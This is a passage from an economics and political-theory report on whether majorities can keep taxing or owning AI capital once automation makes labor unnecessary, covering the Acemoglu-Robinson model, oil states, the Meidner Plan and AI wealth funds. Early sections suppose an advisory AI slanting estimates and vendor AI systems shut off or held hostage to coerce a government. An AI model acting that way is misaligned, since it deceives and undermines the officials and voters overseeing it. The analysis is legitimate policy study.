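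The leniency could be slight. A wealth tax requires someone to estimate what private companies are worth, and honest estimates differ. If auditors consistently value reinvestors' companies 20 percent too low, a 2.5 percent tax becomes a 2 percent tax. At a 5 percent return, the reinvestors' fortunes would be about 28 percent larger after 50 years than under correct valuations. With a 100 percent return and a 50 percent tax, the same undervaluation would make their fortunes nearly twice as large after ten years.

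Economists' estimates of how many owners leave because of a wealth tax differ widely, for largely legitimate reasons. An AI system that advises the legislature could therefore favor the higher estimates without stating anything false. A company that supplies police software might only have to withhold its help. If a court ordered the seizure of an owner's assets and the police relied on that owner's systems to find them, the owner could shut the systems off that morning under some clause of the license agreement.

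Owners have always tried to influence officials, but corrupting a thousand human auditors requires approaching them one at a time, and any of them may reveal the attempt. A change to a shared AI model can reach every copy overnight. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, each dollar would buy more power. Threatening to withhold help would also work much faster than threatening to stop investing, because a fall in investment takes months or years to hurt a government.

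A tax office could protect itself by owning its models, running them on its own computers, and having both human staff and rival companies' systems check a sample of the valuations. The same precautions would make sense for the police and the army. Officials rather than owners would then control the state's machines, which helps the majority only if those officials are still accountable to voters.

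## Whether votes keep their force when labor is not needed

Officials who control the state's machines can still ignore the people who elected them. Whether they would depends on why rulers have obeyed voters. Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), argue that elites extended the vote mostly because poor people were threatening to revolt and wouldn't have believed a mere promise of better treatment.

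### Why elites gave up power

Their model has a rich elite that governs and a poorer majority of citizens who can't vote. In some years, perhaps because of a war or a depression, the citizens can organize a revolt. In such a year the elite can repress them, give them the vote, or keep power and set a tax whose revenue everyone shares. Unless the elite chooses repression, the citizens then decide whether to revolt.

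Acemoglu (2026), in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, a set of lecture slides, gives the condition for a revolt. Let θ be the share of all income that goes to the rich. A revolt always succeeds, but it permanently destroys a fraction μ of the economy, and the citizens divide what is left. They have 1 − θ of the old income if they do nothing and 1 − μ if they revolt. Without any sharing, they therefore revolt when

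θ > μ.

Suppose the average income is $100,000, the richest tenth receive 60 percent of all income, and a revolt would destroy half of the economy. The tax that citizens would vote for adds $15,000 a year to each one's income. A revolt is possible this year and in half of all later years, and people value next year's income at 96 percent of this year's. The citizens then compare these outcomes:

| Outcome | Value to each citizen, as a steady yearly income |
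|---|---|
| Nothing changes | $44,400 |
| The elite shares income whenever a revolt is possible | $52,200 |
| Revolt | $55,600 |
| Citizens get the vote | $59,400 |

Sharing without the vote is worth so little because the elite stops as soon as the danger passes. If a revolt is possible in a fraction q of years and people value next year at a fraction β of this year, a promise to share is worth 1 − β(1 − q) of a permanent transfer. That is 52 percent here, or $7,800 a year instead of $15,000. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), explaining the Nobel prize that Acemoglu and Robinson shared with Simon Johnson, calls this a commitment problem. The elite can't bind itself to a promise it will later gain by breaking. Elections solve the problem because citizens set the tax every year, including the years when they couldn't revolt.

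Fear of the next revolt can make the elite's promises somewhat more believable, but Acemoglu shows that it doesn't make them fully so. Some politicians also cited the threat of revolt to explain their choices. Earl Grey, the prime minister who brought electoral reform to the British Parliament in 1831, said its principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

The elite can also use repression to avoid democracy. In the example, democracy would cost the rich about 27 percent of their income every year, whereas they would pay for repression only in years when revolt is a threat. They would prefer repression if it cost less than about 52 percent of their income in those years. Greater inequality makes repression more attractive because voters would choose a higher tax. In the model, democracy arises at middling levels of inequality, because nobody wants to revolt in very equal countries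 and the elite would rather repress in very unequal ones.

Other economists give different reasons for extending the vote. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that some of the elite wanted a wider electorate because politicians were wasting money on favors to small groups. Oded Galor and Omer Moav argue that owners gained from a better-educated workforce. Full automation would remove the motive to educate workers but not necessarily the motive to curb wasteful spending, so democracy may have some support that does not depend on labor or revolt.

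### Without rebels or workers

If machines did all the work and all the policing, nearly all income would go to owners, so θ would approach 1 and citizens would have more to gain from a revolt than ever. But if the machines made revolt hopeless, μ would effectively be 1 every year, and θ couldn't exceed it. In Acemoglu's words, the elite "can stay in power without repressing, redistributing or democratizing".

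That result applies to countries without elections. For countries that already have them, the basic model assumes that democracy is permanent. The book also covers coups, where the threat of revolt protects democracy as well as creating it. In the example, a coup in a quiet year would free the rich from the tax for only two years on average before the citizens could threaten them again, but it would free them permanently if the threat never returned.

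Workers also have power that doesn't depend on violence. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that apartheid in South Africa ended partly because the white-owned economy increasingly needed African workers. Repression disrupted production and, together with foreign sanctions, made apartheid less profitable. If robots ran the factories, a general strike would not stop production.

Acemoglu and Robinson called democracy's future "bright" in 2006, partly because workers' skills were becoming more important relative to land and machines. They expected this to create a large middle class and reduce conflict over redistribution. Full automation would reverse the trend by making workers' skills less important.

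They argue that white South African owners feared majority rule less once they could move more of their wealth abroad. A treaty or exit tax that kept reinvestors' wealth within the government's reach would remove this reassurance and give reinvestors a stronger reason to end elections. A government that makes it harder to move wealth abroad may therefore need better protection against a coup.

### What states have needed people for

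Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that governments have heeded people out of need as well as fear. Their argument has four premises, some much stronger than others.

The historical premise is that how well states treat their citizens depends largely on how much they need them. States wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers, so they built schools and extended political rights. Even routine tax collection depends on most people paying without being forced. This need is plausibly part of the explanation, but its effect is hard to separate from that of religious and moral movements that wanted the same reforms.

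The technical premise is that AI can replace people in all of these roles. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages. Machines could also replace soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Clerks and judges can resist in smaller ways, such as delaying an unjust order or reading a harsh law leniently. Under full automation, this premise is nearly true by definition, unless a country deliberately keeps people in these jobs.

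The incentive premise, that governments respond less to people they no longer need, is the most doubtful of the four. A government that could safely ignore its voters doesn't automatically gain by doing so, and many officials believe in democracy. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that a government would lose less by taking away people's rights than it does now. They also describe a mild version in which elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means, and oversight committees rely on AI as well. Voters could then replace every politician and still change very little.

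Finally, people would have to be unable to reverse the change. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to detect unrest early enough for the state to stop it, which would make protest and revolution ineffective.

The end of conscription is a small test of the argument about need. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973, and most other rich democracies later did the same. None of them took the vote away from the young men they no longer needed. But top tax rates fell in many of these countries over the same period, and the top rate in the United States went from 70 percent to 37 percent. Conscription was only one of many influences on taxes, so this is weak evidence for the mild version of the argument, in which people keep their votes but get less from them.

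### What oil did to democracy

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares a future with AI to an oil state. A ruler with oil wells can pay the army and live in luxury without educating anyone. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that get their income from AI to have just as little reason to invest in people.

Political scientists call a country like this a rentier state, one that lives on income it can collect without its population's work or cooperation. Michael Ross, in *Politics of the resource curse*, credits the modern use of the idea to Middle East scholars of the 1970s. In 2001 he tested it on data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil were less democratic. Oil governments taxed their people lightly, which may have weakened demands for representation, and they spent heavily on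 security forces.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this finding in 2011. Because countries with oil differ from others in many ways, Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases back to the nineteenth century. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as their resource income grew. In 2014 Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reanalyzed the data and found that oil did hinder democracy, but only from about 1980. Before the nationalizations of the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit, so dictators had less to spend.

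Smith and Waldner likewise suggest in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the political curse may exist only at certain times or in certain places. The United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and stayed democratic, and oil revenue arguably sustained democracy in Venezuela for decades. The political scientist Thad Dunning argues that in cases like Venezuela, a government with oil money doesn't need to tax the rich heavily, so the rich have less reason to overthrow it.

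Dunning's explanation is unfavorable for a majority facing reinvestors. Oil revenue reassures the rich because the state can collect it without taxing them, but a tax on AI wealth would fall on the people with the most reason to end elections.

Kuwait is closer to the feared outcome. Most employed Kuwaiti citizens work for the state, which gets most of its revenue from oil. For decades Kuwaitis elected a parliament that regularly embarrassed ministers. In May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years, but citizens kept their salaries and subsidies. A ruler can therefore take away people's votes while continuing to pay them, although Kuwait's parliament never had the power to choose the government.

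### Norway, the hard case

Norway gave all men the vote in 1898 and all women in 1913, decades before oil companies found its first large oil field in 1969. It has remained one of the world's most democratic countries since then. The state takes 78 percent of oil companies' profits in tax and owns large stakes in the fields. Listhaug (2005), in *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway*, describes these arrangements as an attempt to keep oil wealth under political control.

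Norway even restrained its own state oil company, Statoil. The state founded it in 1972, and by the early 1980s many politicians feared that its income would make it too powerful. In 1984, parliament agreed to move much of Statoil's share of the oil fields into direct state ownership. PESD, an energy research program at Stanford University, calls the history messy and political, but credits Norway with a system of government that could curb Statoil when necessary.

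Elections have survived resource wealth in Botswana as well as Norway, though Norway was already rich and Botswana was one of the world's poorest countries at independence in 1966. Diamonds then became a major source of government income. Botswana has held regular elections since independence, and in 2024 its voters removed the party that had governed for 58 years. *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?* (Torvik, 2009) also contrasts Norway and Botswana with Nigeria and Venezuela, but it measures success by economic growth.

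Norway is good evidence that a democracy can survive when its government collects large sums from a few companies. Like Norway before oil, today's rich democracies would already have well-established elections when the AI money arrived. But Norwegians have kept working. Their oil fund covers only about a quarter of the government's budget, and most of the rest comes from an economy that depends on teachers, engineers and nurses. The government also still relies on human police and soldiers. Norway's experience therefore doesn't show what happens when a government gains a new source of income and no longer needs its old ones.

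### Taxes still need someone to pay them

Goldstein and Salib think the comparison with oil states rests on a misreading. The economist Hazem Beblawi, whose work on rentier states Kulveit and colleagues cite, counted a country as a rentier state only if its rent came mainly from abroad, so even a substantial domestic rent would not qualify. In the classic Gulf case, the government also owns the oil and needs few citizens to extract and sell it. If a government taxed privately owned AI, by contrast, its citizens would own the machines. The government would lose revenue if those owners refused to pay or stopped production, just as it does now when workers strike.

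This is a good answer to the fear of a government that needs nobody. It doesn't help the majority much if a few reinvestors own most of the assets, because the government would then depend on them for its money and have little need of anyone else. Goldstein and Salib reply that ownership depends on policy, and that if voters receive large transfers, many will buy assets and the government will come to depend on a broad group of owners. That could work if redistribution began while votes still had force, but it doesn't explain how people without assets would obtain redistribution after their votes had lost that force.

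Goldstein and Salib therefore offer a second defense that works even if ownership is concentrated. It relies on selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues developed to explain how leaders stay in power. A leader has to satisfy a winning coalition, the group whose support is enough to stay in power. If the coalition has 100 members, $1 billion pays for $10 million in favors to each. If it has five million, the same money comes to only $200 each, so the leader does better to spend it on hospitals and roads that everyone can use.

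That calculation does not depend on whether voters work. Goldstein and Salib conclude that if one private company owned all AI labor, it would be "politically easy to expropriate that company and redistribute broadly", or to regulate it heavily. Growth would suffer, but voters would gain. The arrangement would be stable because the extreme concentration that alarms other writers would leave the owners vastly outnumbered by voters outside the company.

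This argument is weakest where it assumes that the winning coalition stays large. Elections make the coalition large only while leaders who lose them actually leave power. That requires soldiers, judges and officials to obey the winner, so they belong to the coalition too, whatever their constitutional role. If machines replace them, the coalition could shrink to the people who command the machines.

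### If the company also runs the army

Suppose the only AI company also operates the army's drones and the tax office's computers. Seventy percent of voters support a party that promises to nationalize it. Parliament passes the law and a court orders the transfer of the company's shares, so on paper the public now owns it.

But the directors still hold the passwords and encryption keys, so the AI systems keep obeying them. Without attacking anyone, the company can ground the drones for a safety inspection, delay the month's payments to households, and offer to restore both once parliament has reconsidered. People who live on those payments might want a compromise within weeks. The majority has lost the means to carry out its decision, even though it is as large as before.

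Small changes to the scenario change the outcome. If the government holds the keys and has staff who can run the systems, expropriation is about as easy as Goldstein and Salib expect. If three rival companies each supply part of the army, two of them might help the government take over the third, though they would hesitate if they expected to be next. If officials hold the keys but no longer fear elections, they can seize the company and keep the proceeds.

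Goldstein and Salib could fairly answer that no sensible democracy would give one company so much power. An elected government awards the contracts, and it could insist on several suppliers and on holding its own keys. Washington's two disputes with Anthropic in 2026 show that a government with alternatives can still overrule an AI company. But the government has to secure those alternatives beforehand, perhaps when a single supplier is cheaper and better than its rivals. A majority can easily expropriate a lone company only if the majority already controls the country's armed force without that company's help.

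### The power to destroy

Trammell and Patel suggest that people might instead hold political power because they can destroy things, even if nobody needs their labor. AI could spread this ability widely, for instance by making it easier to engineer a virus. A worker could threaten to release one unless the rich paid $100,000 a year. That would be a crime today, but they regard the law here as a political choice. They hope that, with some imagination, a society could give people enough of this power to demand a say in its laws without letting them cause a global catastrophe. They compare this to exercise, which people took up deliberately once their work no longer kept them fit.

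Goldstein and Salib also argue that new technology may help a state find rebels but may make powerful weapons cheap, the danger in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis". Leaders might then have more to fear from citizens than they do now, and more reason to keep them content. But Bostrom suggested much closer surveillance as one possible protection against such weapons, and that would also make revolt harder.

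Jan Kulveit replied in a comment under Trammell's essay that biological weapons threaten a state less the more it runs on machines, because they kill people. An engineered virus would not damage a data center in orbit. He argues that if the threat did work, a large, free population would become a liability, and a self-interested state would try to make it smaller or easier to control. Kulveit doesn't rule out effective violence in the short term but expects the opportunity for revolt to disappear.

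The reply is strongest against a state with no humans in charge. This report is about human owners with obedient machines, and those owners can catch a virus like anyone else. But the threat is less believable because very rich owners could live behind filters in remote places, while the voters in whose name someone made it would be among the first victims.

Destructive power also has little connection with majority rule, because a weapon gives a veto to anyone reckless enough to use it, including a small minority that the majority opposes. Reinvestors would have weapons too, and probably better ones. A safer substitute, such as the kill switches discussed in *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), would give citizens something close to a strike by letting them stop machines without hurting anybody.

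### People whom nobody needs for work

Trammell and Ho also think the pessimists may be too fatalistic. Almost every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labor has little market value, such as the elderly, the disabled and the destitute. Public pensions alone cost rich countries about 8 percent of national income on average. These transfers have lasted for generations, even though the recipients have no armies and produce little that they could withhold.

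Trammell and Ho explain how redistribution could continue even if no one needs the recipients. If one rich person evades taxes, the others' taxes pay for the courts and police who punish the evader. Each rich person pays because they expect the rest to enforce the law against anyone who stops. Trammell and Ho admit that this guarantee is fragile. A shock or a new bargain among the rich could end it. By the same logic, citizens could live on charity that robot owners required of one another, but nobody proposes relying on that.

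People with severe lifelong disabilities are a better test than pensioners. Most pensioners once worked and paid contributions, and today's workers expect to grow old too. Many severely disabled people will never do paid work, yet rich democracies spend a great deal on their care, which is evidence that people don't support each other only out of need. But they are a small minority, and supporting them doesn't threaten anyone's power. Their treatment also depends on who governs. Nazi Germany murdered about 250,000 disabled people, whom its propaganda described as a burden on the productive. So the generosity of democracies toward people who can't work doesn't show that democracy would survive if nobody worked.

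### Which observations would separate the views

Governments haven't yet stopped depending on wages. Personal income taxes and social security contributions still supply about half of tax revenue in rich countries. As that share falls, the two sides should expect different things:

| What happens | If governments respond to people mainly because they need them | If elections are enough |
|---|---|---|
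| Tax revenue shifts from wages to AI profits | Benefits for people without jobs shrink as a share of revenue | Benefits grow, because more voters rely on them |
| Some states own their AI industry, while others tax private owners | Both kinds of state neglect voters | Mainly the states that own it do |
| Machines replace most soldiers and police | Governments restrict protests and elections more | Restrictions change little |
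| An elected government confronts a company that supplies its army | The government gives way | The government wins and changes supplier |

The most useful comparison comes from Goldstein and Salib's point about ownership, because countries will probably make different choices about ownership and researchers won't have to wait for full automation to study them. Researchers would need to follow the same countries over time, as Haber and Menaldo did with oil, because governments that already ignore their voters may be quicker to take over an AI industry or automate the police.

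In the mild version, elections continue as before, so a better warning sign would be what happens after the majority wins a vote that large owners oppose. If voters approve a wealth tax, for example, researchers can compare the revenue the law should raise with what the tax office collects, and see whether the gap grows as machines replace the office's staff.

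## Giving the public ownership instead of a claim on taxes

A majority that expects to lose power could use it now to acquire capital. If the public owned a large part of the machines, it would receive their returns as an owner and wouldn't need to win a fight over taxes every year. How safe this would be depends on who holds the shares and what they can do with them.

### From gifts to kill switches

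Trammell and Ho rank schemes for sharing the returns by how much control over capital they give citizens. Philanthropy gives none, because robot owners choose to support everyone else. A universal basic income pays everyone cash out of taxes, so citizens influence companies only through the laws they vote for. A sovereign wealth fund, which the state owns on the public's behalf, can also vote as a shareholder. Universal basic capital gives every citizen income-earning assets, such as shares in an index fund. Citizens would have the most control if they owned machines with kill switches, which let an owner redirect a machine, shut it down or destroy it.

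| Scheme | If companies move abroad | If the government changes | If holders sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Donors decide whether to keep giving | Little changes | There is nothing to sell |
| Basic income | Tax revenue may fall, and payments with it | A new law can cut the payments | There is nothing to sell, but people may borrow against future payments |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The fund keeps its votes and dividends | The new government controls the shares | Only the state can sell |
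| Universal basic capital | Citizens keep their votes and dividends | It would have to take property from millions of people | Ownership concentrates again |
| Capital with kill switches | Owners can stop any machine their signal still reaches | It would also have to disarm the switches | The buyer gets the switch |

Shares have the clearest advantage over taxes when companies relocate. But a share is a legal claim, and a haven that wanted to attract reinvestors could let companies cancel shares held by foreign governments and citizens.

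Trammell and Ho don't treat the ranking as strict. A fund that uses its votes aggressively may give citizens more say than millions of small shareholders who never vote. Trammell and Ho also admit that kill switches "might sound cartoonish" and would be dangerous if done badly. Reinvestors could also get around the switches by building machines without them until the citizens' machines no longer mattered much.

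The government could instead hand out cash and let people choose whether to buy shares. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why it might give them ownership instead. People who are used to living on wages may save too little. A large fund can invest in many private companies that small investors can't. And widespread ownership may protect everyone, including people who own nothing, from domination by the richest. Individuals have little reason to hold shares for the sake of that protection, since selling one person's shares barely changes the balance of power.

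### Rudolf Meidner's arithmetic

One of the boldest plans for public ownership in a rich democracy grew out of a wage problem in Sweden. The main union confederation, LO, bargained for equal pay for equal work, whether or not an employer could afford more. The most profitable companies therefore paid less than they could have, and their workers' wage restraint enriched shareholders. Meidner (1978), in *Employee Investment Funds*, calls these gains "excess profits". LO's 1971 congress wanted a remedy, and the LO economist Rudolf Meidner, together with Anna Hedborg and Gunnar Fond, presented one on 27 August 1975.

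Under the Meidner Plan, every company above a certain size would issue new voting shares worth 20 percent of its yearly profit and give them to union-controlled funds. In *The Meidner Plan for Socialism*, Bruenig compares this to a corporate income tax that takes no cash out of the company but leaves existing shareholders owning a smaller part of it. The funds could never sell their shares, and no individual worker would own any. Much of the dividend income would pay for workers' education, research and culture.

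Suppose a company has capital worth 100 kronor and earns 10. It issues new shares worth 2, so the old shareholders now hold 100 shares out of 102. If profit is a fraction p of capital, the funds' share after n years is

1 − 1/(1 + 0.2p)^n.

At a 10 percent profit, this reaches half after 35 years. LO's own figures, which Ikebe (2022) reproduces in *Contradictions of Social Democracy*, are slightly lower:

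| Years | 5% profit | 10% profit | 15% profit | 20% profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 9% | 13% | 17% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% | 24% | 30% |
| 20 | 18% | 32% | 43% | 52% |
| 35 | 29% | 49% | 62% | 72% |
| 50 | 38% | 62% | 75% | 84% |

Control could pass sooner than majority ownership, because the largest shareholder often needs much less than half the votes to control a company. According to OnLabor, working control of Volvo was projected to pass in five years and majority ownership within twenty.

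The formula is attractive to a majority facing owners who reinvest, because the funds gain ownership faster when returns rise. At a 100 percent profit, the funds would own half of a company in less than four years, with no change in the law.

If the public spent much of its return while private owners reinvested all of theirs, the funds would end up with only part of all capital. The public's share would level off where its spending equaled the value of the new shares issued to the funds, which is a fifth of all profit. That share would be about 40 percent of all capital if the public spent half of its return, and about 20 percent if it spent everything.

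The plan would fail after full automation because it covered only companies with at least 50 or 100 employees, and fully automated companies would have no employees. LO's researchers discussed a threshold based on capital but never settled on one.

### The law that Sweden passed

LO's congress adopted the plan in June 1976, after a survey of 18,000 members found overwhelming support. Three months later the Social Democrats lost power for the first time in 44 years. Their leaders had never liked the plan. The party's board rejected even a 1978 compromise that exempted companies with fewer than 500 employees.

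Kjell-Olof Feldt, the party's economic spokesman, then designed a version meant instead to raise money for investment. Companies would pay cash out of unusually high profits, and the funds would use it to buy shares. An owner who didn't want the funds as a shareholder could refuse to sell. Only about 130 of Sweden's roughly 100,000 joint-stock companies were listed on the stock exchange.

Employers fought this mild version much harder than the original. They spent an estimated 60 million kronor in 1982, more than all the parties spent on that year's election. On 4 October 1983, 75,000 people marched through Stockholm against the funds. Parliament passed the law that December by 164 votes to 158. Feldt, by then finance minister, was there to defend the funds, but a photographer caught him writing a rude verse about them during the debate.

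Sweden's wage-earner fund law created five regional funds, none of which could own more than 8 percent of a company, and ended contributions to them after seven years. By 1990 the funds had collected about 15 billion kronor, less than 3 percent of the value of the Stockholm exchange. Their investments did well, earning around 15 percent a year, but Pontusson and Kuruvilla (1992) found in *Swedish wage-earner funds* that the funds gave workers little influence over companies. A center-right government won the 1991 election and dissolved the funds, and most of the money went to scientific research.

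The owners usually get the blame, as in Jacobin's *Fifty Years Ago, Sweden Charted a Path to Socialism* (2025), which says "terrified elites" dismantled the plan. Ikebe, who is just as sympathetic to Meidner, blames the party's leaders, because they had abandoned share issues before most of the owners' campaign took place. The employers' budget for 1978, only about 1.4 million kronor, supports Ikebe. But the leaders may have backed down without a campaign because they depended on private investment for jobs, as Lindblom's theory of business power would predict. The owners' money probably did more to make the weaker version of the plan unpopular than to stop share issues. Net approval of union-run funds fell from minus 13 points in 1979 to minus 39 in 1982.

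The design also made the funds easy to abolish, because no Swede lost personal income when they closed. The president of the metalworkers' union had seen this problem in 1981, when he demanded a direct link between the funds and each member's personal finances.

### Funds built on oil

Norway and Alaska had an easier start because the state already owned the oil and didn't have to take shares from anyone. Norway made its first deposit in 1996, and its fund, which invests only abroad, now owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares. By convention, the government spends about 3 percent of the fund each year on ordinary public services, though parliament can spend more at any time.

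Alaska's constitution has required the state to save at least a quarter of its mineral royalties in a permanent fund since 1976, and the state has paid every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. Legislators can spend the fund's earnings, but they can't spend the principal without a constitutional amendment. In 1999 more than 80 percent of voters opposed using the earnings to pay for government. When oil revenue collapsed, Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 dividend by half anyway, to about $1,000, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. The dividend made the fund popular enough to survive, but it didn't give voters control over the size of their payments.

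In the newsletter post *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) objects that AI companies are very different from the industries behind these two funds. The most important difference for a majority is that AI companies already have private owners, who would have to give up or sell their shares.

### Public stakes in AI companies

Some of these owners have themselves proposed public ownership. On 6 April 2026 OpenAI published a policy paper that suggested a "Public Wealth Fund", which would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. According to The Decoder, the fund would buy a wide range of assets, including AI companies. The Decoder also quotes the paper's warning that the gains may concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI". *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". Moon (2026) reported in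 *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* that by July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that each leading AI company give the government 5 percent of its shares.

President Trump said in early June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, though Anthropic was not taking part in the plan for companies to donate shares, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). He was still exploring the idea later that month, according to Hale's *'It would make 'em rich'* (2026). His administration had already acquired about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, mostly in return for subsidies that Intel was already due to receive. The government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so the public's investment came with very little control.

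Senator Bernie Sanders wants both. A bill he introduced on 18 June 2026 would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in shares, on the stock of the largest AI companies. According to Fortune (2026), it would apply to those with more than $200 million in yearly sales. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and could block decisions that hurt the public. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5 percent yearly dividend would pay everyone in America more than $1,000. Altman's 5 percent stake would pay about $100 per person if it covered the same companies.

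WinBuzzer's *Bernie Sanders Proposes $7 Trillion AI Wealth Fund Bill* (2026) reports that the bill had no number and had seen no committee action by 22 June. Hornstein's *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* suggests that state pension funds that hold Anthropic shares may profit from the boom long before any of these proposals becomes law.

However, a small form of universal basic capital has become law. Under a tax act of July 2025, the federal government puts $1,000 into an account for each American child born from 2025 through 2028. The money goes into stock funds, and the child generally can't withdraw it before turning 18.

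Even Sanders's 50 percent public stake would shrink over time if the public spent its dividend and the other shareholders reinvested theirs. The rate would depend on how the dividend compares with the return. If the public spent 5 percent of its stake each year, like a foundation's payout, it would own 8 percent of the combined total after 50 years at a 5 percent return. At a 100 percent return, it would still own 44 percent after ten years. A public stake therefore lasts longer when returns are high, but after a one-time transfer it would still keep shrinking. Meidner's yearly share issues would have prevented this.

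### Raids, rules and sales

A large public fund is a tempting target for theft. Officials and their associates stole about $4.5 billion from the Malaysian state fund 1MDB between 2009 and 2015, according to American prosecutors. Private accounts are safer, but a government can still seize them. In 2008, Argentina's government took over about $30 billion that workers had saved in individual pension accounts.

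Political capture of the commission could be worse than theft. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* objects to how much power the commission would have. The president would nominate its members from a list that Congress provides, and the Senate would confirm them. This gives voters some control over the AI industry as long as elections work. If elections stopped working, whoever held the government would also hold half of the votes in the companies that run the government's machines.

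Ownership can also change what the public wants from government. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspects that AI companies may want a state stake partly as insurance against regulation. With a $7 trillion fund, a safety rule that lowered the companies' value by 1 percent would cost the public $70 billion, and people who lived on the dividends might vote against it. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue that critics of such stakes overlook the "civic dividends". These benefits would have to be large to outweigh a threat to everyone's income.

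Citizens who own shares themselves may sell them. In 1992 Russia gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people who needed money sold their vouchers for a few dollars, and ownership of the best companies soon became concentrated among a few people.

A ban on sales can prevent this. When Congress settled Alaska Native land claims in 1971, it gave about 80,000 people shares in new Native corporations and barred them from selling for 20 years. Congress later extended the ban indefinitely unless a corporation's shareholders vote to lift it, and Native people still hold most of the shares. But children born after the settlement got shares only if they inherited them or their corporation voted to issue more. A universal scheme would need new capital for every new citizen.

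Companies can also weaken shareholders who never sell, by giving their shares fewer votes. Some old shares in the Swedish telephone company Ericsson carried 1,000 times as many votes as others. Meidner's plan therefore required that the funds' shares carry full votes, since otherwise the public could own most of a company and still be outvoted on every decision.

### New kinds of capital

Shares can lose their importance even if nobody sells or steals them. Europe's landed aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and much of the political power, but within two centuries they were a minor economic force. Their wealth was in farmland, while growth came from factories and railways. Many industrialists started with one mill and expanded by reinvesting its profits, so they never had to sell anyone a share.

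A public fund could repeat the aristocrats' mistake, because an index fund holds companies that are already on the stock exchange and misses much of the growth of new ones. If existing owners fail to capture 1 percent of the economy's new wealth in each round of growth, and the newcomers' gains compound in the same way, the existing owners' share falls by half after about 69 rounds. Faster growth makes the rounds shorter. Sanders's fund would be especially likely to miss new growth because it couldn't sell its AI stocks to buy into whatever came next. Passive shareholders also know much less about a company than its managers do, so their control can be weak even where their stake is large.

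Obedient AI would solve most of this problem. An aristocrat's steward knew about farming, while the people who understood factories worked for themselves. If the public owned 40 percent of all capital and had AI as good as anyone's, about 40 percent of the new AI inventors, managers and investors would work for the public. They would spot new industries as early as the reinvestors' AIs did, start companies for the public, and tell it honestly what its managers were doing.

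The reply depends on the public having equal access to AI advice and to investments. A laboratory could keep its best model for its own investments, and good advice can't help the public buy shares that a founder won't sell. Even with equal access, AI advice only ensures that the public earns the same return as the reinvestors. The public would still fall behind because it spends part of that return on living expenses. To keep its share of ownership, it would have to live on very little or keep receiving new shares, which someone would have to make the companies issue every year.

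## What the power to expropriate costs

A government that can make companies issue new shares to the public every year can also take everything else the companies own. People with far less wealth than the reinvestors may fear that power too, and people who expect a seizure change their behavior long before it happens.

### Why savers expect a second levy

A surprise capital levy is attractive because, unlike a yearly tax, it distorts no decision. People cannot go back and save less. Hemel contrasts two results in tax theory. In 1976 Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz showed that, under their assumptions, a government that sets its taxes before anyone has saved should leave capital untaxed. In 1980 Stanley Fischer found that, after people had saved, the same government would want to raise all its revenue from capital, even if that meant taking all of it.

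Suppose an owner can spend $100 today or invest it and have $150 next year. The owner dislikes waiting, so they will invest only if at least $110 will be left after tax.

| What the owner expects | What the government does | Owner gets | Public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No levy | Takes nothing | $150 | $0 |
| A 25% levy | Takes 25% | $112.50 | $37.50 |
| No levy | Takes everything | $0 | $150 |
| Total seizure | Would take everything | $100, spent at once | $0 |

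The public does best under what Fischer called a "benevolent dissembling government", which promises no levy and then takes everything. This works only if owners believe the promise, and a 27 percent chance of total seizure is enough to make this owner spend the money instead. A majority collects $37.50 if it can bind itself to a 25 percent levy, but nothing if owners expect it to take everything. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott therefore suggested in 1977 that workers in control of policy might rationally choose a constitution that stops them from expropriating capitalists.

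Reinvestors don't fit the example, because they never wanted to spend the $100. Fear of a levy might lead them to hide the money or move it abroad, but it would mostly discourage the other owners from saving. If those owners reinvested 30 percent of their returns instead of 50, the wealth tax needed to hold shares steady at a 5 percent return would rise from 2.5 to 3.5 percent. A levy that other owners also fear can therefore widen the gap it is supposed to close. Setting a high threshold for the levy would reduce this effect, since most savers never expect to reach it.

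A levy on reinvestors would also have to be repeated. In the earlier example, taking half their wealth would undo about 29 years of divergence at a 5 percent return, but less than two and a half years at 100 percent. A government that promised never to repeat the levy would have to break its word or let the reinvestors pull ahead again. A promise to charge a fixed yearly tax is more believable.

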